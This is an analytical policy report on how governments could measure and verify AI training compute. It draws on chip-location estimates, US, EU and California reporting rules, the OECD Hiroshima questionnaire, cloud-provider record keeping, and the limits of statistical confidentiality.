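In March 2026, Epoch AI's data-centre database had no location for about 15 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents. On the standard assumptions, those chips could support more than 450 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Most were probably doing ordinary work at sites that analysts had not yet found or that were too small to include. With that much uncertainty, a researcher can still study global growth, but an inspector cannot rule out a particular run.

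An incomplete count of chips is often enough for planning. If a survey covers a representative half of a country's chips, doubling the result gives a useful estimate of the total. But a regulator cannot infer from that half that the other half contains no large cluster. The uncounted chips are also unlikely to resemble the counted ones, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their largest clusters secret, and anyone using smuggled chips has legal reasons to do the same. Epoch AI does not explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into China when it estimates who owns the world's supply.

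Officials could use sales records to find some of these omissions. If chip companies had delivered 50,000 H100s to a country and its register listed only 38,000, 12,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for three training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each in 90 days. Some might have broken, and owners might have resold others abroad. To find out, officials would need delivery records that identify the buyer and destination, which Epoch AI's public sales estimates do not provide.

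## Reporting duties, statistical confidentiality and the data oversight needs

Companies hold most of the records that public estimates lack, including who bought which chips, who rents them and what runs on them. Few will volunteer these records, so a government that wants them has to require someone to report them. Executive Order 14110, which was revoked in January 2025, put reporting duties on developers, owners of large clusters and cloud providers. The main AI laws now in force in Europe and California put their reporting duties on developers.

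### American reports on models and clusters

Under the order, a company developing a large general-purpose model had to tell the federal government about its current and planned training, how it protected that training from attack, and who held the model's weights. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models. Where the developer and the cluster's owner were different companies, officials could have compared their reports.

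The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any new cluster above the size threshold, that it planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, which is a very small burden for a company spending $100 million on a training run.

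The cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s, was too high to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. On the assumptions used earlier, about 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold for models, in 90 days. The developer would have had to declare the run, but nobody would have had to file a separate report on the hardware.

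The threshold was also ambiguous. Commerce excluded "sparsity", which doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the arithmetic, but did not specify how many bits each number should have. About 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

For models, the proposal applied to a single training run. California's threshold covers a model's cumulative compute, which, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), includes any material modification after the original run. If a developer used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed California's threshold, but the developer could have argued that these were two separate runs, neither reportable to Commerce.

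Critics of the proposal included Omaar (2024), who objected to its use of compute thresholds, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the order behind it was revoked two months later. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which Commerce had relied on for its power to demand them, so a later administration could try to require them again.

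### Disclosure in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts. The AI Office can also request the model's technical documentation, so it can obtain a compute figure for a particular model, but only the figure the developer reports.

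California relies more on publication. SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, and send information on catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*). The framework has to cover how the company secures unreleased weights and governs its internal use of frontier models, and the reports cover capabilities, intended uses and the results of risk assessments (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

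SB 53 does not require developers to disclose training compute, even though compute determines which models it covers. A company calculates its own total, and if it gets 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it can treat the model as outside the law without showing anyone its work. Anthropic's disclosure makes this gap more important, because the state has no figure of its own to check.

### The Hiroshima framework

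The OECD questions AI developers directly through a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 and asked the OECD to find ways to monitor it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting standard questionnaire, which launched in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. The OECD publishes each response in full, under the name of the organisation that submitted it.

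Neither version of the questionnaire has a question about training compute, though it would be an obvious place for one. The first, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers risk, security, transparency and similar subjects in mostly open questions. The second, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is longer and includes questions on AI agents, the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, and statistics on how people use AI. It has nothing on FLOP, chips or cluster size. Its closest item is a tick-box for environmental research, which gives "computational efficiency" as an example.

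The omission makes sense because version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, is meant to attract smaller companies and organisations that only use AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Most of these organisations have no training compute worth reporting. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the launch list, though organisations can submit a report at any time.

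Version 2.0 of the questionnaire directs some questions to model developers alone, such as where their training data comes from. The OECD could also ask them for the training compute of each major model, in broad bands (below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, and above 10<sup>26</sup>), and which stages of training the figure includes. Companies might be more willing to publish a band than an exact number. Voluntary answers would not expose a developer that wanted to hide something, but they could help correct outside estimates. According to the OECD, ministers have named both the questionnaire and the live data on AI compute among their priorities for the Global Partnership on AI. The two projects do not share any measure of compute.

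### Cloud providers as a second witness

A developer's own report needs an independent check, and the company that rents out the chips could often provide one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for these providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would keep data on how much compute each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their use matched what they had declared. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off compute to customers who broke the rules. Banks already do much the same when they identify customers, record transactions and block suspicious payments.

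Much of the data needed for oversight can be gathered without new surveillance, because compute providers already collect useful data to bill customers and keep machines running. Heim and colleagues base this account on interviews, published research and providers' privacy policies.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | What it could show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
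| Names, payment details and network addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Often, with effort |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether machines are working on one job, and what kind | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine | Some do | Actual computation, more precisely | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
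| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer is doing | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most robust of these. Suppose a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the EU's threshold. The invoice does not show whether the customer trained one model or twenty, but it would justify asking. A customer who rented only 500 for the same period could not have reached the threshold even in 8-bit arithmetic, so the provider could leave that customer alone. A national chip total gives the same kind of upper limit, but a limit for a single customer is far more informative.

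The provider would need technical data to find out what kind of job it was. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet, whereas serving a chatbot involves constant traffic with users. Researchers used data from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT to train software that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

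That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider screened 2,000 large jobs, ten of which were reportable training runs, and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would have about 100 false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the checks to hardware that could train a frontier model, asking customers to declare what they are doing, and investigating when the data and the declaration do not match.

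A developer could also try to split a run between providers. Completing 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days requires an average of about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If the developer spent 30 days with each of three providers, each would record only a third of the total but the full speed, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record both. If it used all three at once, each would record only a third of the speed as well, and they could detect the run only by pooling their records.

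Providers cannot currently tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove one such fact without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### Objections to using providers

Customers may reasonably object to a provider watching them for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that frontier developers are few and mostly large companies, and that privacy law protects individuals more than firms. This is a good defence of a scheme limited to frontier developers, but it does not cover a broader American proposal to verify the identity of every foreign cloud customer. Critics said that proposal would harm privacy and competitiveness while doing little against cyberattacks.

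Trade secrets are a harder problem for the largest developers. Records of a training run can reveal how big a company's next model is, when it will be ready and how efficiently the company uses its chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing and also build models that compete with their customers'. They already see their customers' bills, but a duty to classify jobs would give them a reason to look much more closely. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the records themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Officials would then see less, but providers could still learn about their competitors' models from the records.

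Foreign customers also worry that a government could use an oversight scheme to spy on them. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Strict checks in a single country could also drive away the developers with the most to hide, since they can rent compute elsewhere. The direct cost of record keeping should be modest because most of the data already exist. Verification should cost more because it needs new software and staff to investigate alarms.

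The most serious weakness of the provider check is that some developers own their data centres. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, no outside company has records to compare with Google's account. A close financial partnership causes a similar problem, because a provider that profits from the developer's quick progress may be willing to help with a false report. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, with spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. They also suggest a register of chip sales and transfers, which would give officials a record from outside the company. The provider check is likely to work best between rivals, as when Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's cluster Colossus 1.

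### Why a statistical survey cannot fill the gap

Putting the same questions in a national survey of companies might be simpler, but confidentiality rules would limit the use of the answers for oversight. Statistical offices have experience with confidential business data, and the OECD's blueprint already lists many of the indicators. However, the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, require individual data, including data on companies, to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". Regulation 223/2009, the EU's main law on statistics, sets a similar rule for European statistics, with an exception if the company unambiguously consents to another use.

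Suppose a survey reveals that a company has 40,000 H100s that no regulator knew about. The statistical office can include them in the national total but cannot tell the AI Office which company has them. The consent exception is unlikely to help, since a company hiding a cluster from regulators would refuse.

This separation protects the statistics. If a company expects its answer to lead to an inspection, it has a reason to understate how many chips it has or to delay replying. The statistics would become less accurate, and the regulator would gain little, because the companies it most wanted to find would be the first to change their answers.

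Regulators can generally pass data to statistical offices. The UN principles allow statisticians to draw on administrative records, and many countries use tax returns for business statistics. A regulator could therefore keep a register of large clusters, with their owners and locations, and share it with the statistical office to produce totals. A government that wants data for both oversight and statistics should collect it under a regulatory law from the start, and will need penalties and inspections to get honest answers.

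A data collection can be called a survey without being covered by statistical law. The US Commerce Department placed its proposed reporting requirement in its regulations on "industrial base surveys", and the Defense Production Act would have barred it from publishing the answers unless the President decided that secrecy would harm national defence. But officials intended to use the answers to decide whether the government should act, including on the safety of models. In the EU, data centre operators file energy returns under a regulatory law, and the returns for each site are also confidential. In both cases the law restricts who can see the data, whereas statistical law also restricts what officials can do with them.

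Statistical confidentiality can prevent a country from publishing even a total. If one company has 30,000 H100s and the only other owner has 2,000, the smaller company can subtract its own chips from a published total of 32,000 and learn exactly how many its rival has. Statistical offices normally withhold figures like this. Because so few companies own large clusters, the problem would come up often, especially in small countries.

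The OECD's present cloud data come from information that providers make available to customers, so regulators can use them as freely as anyone else. Statistical confidentiality would limit regulators' use of data on chip counts, customers or utilisation if national statistical offices began asking companies for them. Those figures would make the OECD's data more useful for oversight.

### Five questions and who can answer them

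A regulator overseeing frontier models needs to know how many chips there are, where they are, who uses them and for what, and how much computation went into each model. The table is based on the assumptions that companies answer honestly and that a cluster report covers what Executive Order 14110 required.

| Question | OECD cloud data | Statistical survey | Cluster report | Cloud provider's records | Developer's report |
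|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Public cloud zones only | Totals by country or region | **Yes**, above the size threshold | **Yes**, at its own sites | Only if the law asks |
| How many are there? | No | **Yes**, as a total | Combined speed, not a count | **Yes**, at its own sites | Only if the law asks |
| Who uses them? | No | Broad groups of users | Owner only | **Yes**, if the customer's identity is genuine | Its own use only |
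| What are they used for? | No | Broad shares, such as training and inference | No | Probably the type of job | **Yes** |
| How much computation went into one model? | No | No | No | An upper limit for each customer | **Yes** |

The OECD's data help with only the first question, and even there they miss private clusters. The OECD could, however, supply a common way of recording the answers that regulators collect. Governments already differ on basic points. The executive order counted a cluster if its machines had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, while Commerce proposed 300. Some rules add up every stage of a model's training and others look at single runs. The OECD could recommend one definition of a cluster, a standard number format for peak speed, and a list of the training stages that belong in a FLOP total. Countries should also agree on whether to count a multiplication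 followed by an addition as two operations, as Commerce proposed, because a country that counted them as one would report half as much compute.

With shared definitions, the OECD could also publish comparable totals from national registers, such as the number of clusters in each size band and their combined speed. It could do this without naming companies, although small countries might have to merge bands that contain only one owner to keep that owner's data confidential. If a developer split a run between clusters in two countries, shared definitions would let the regulators there add their figures together without first checking whether they had measured the same thing.
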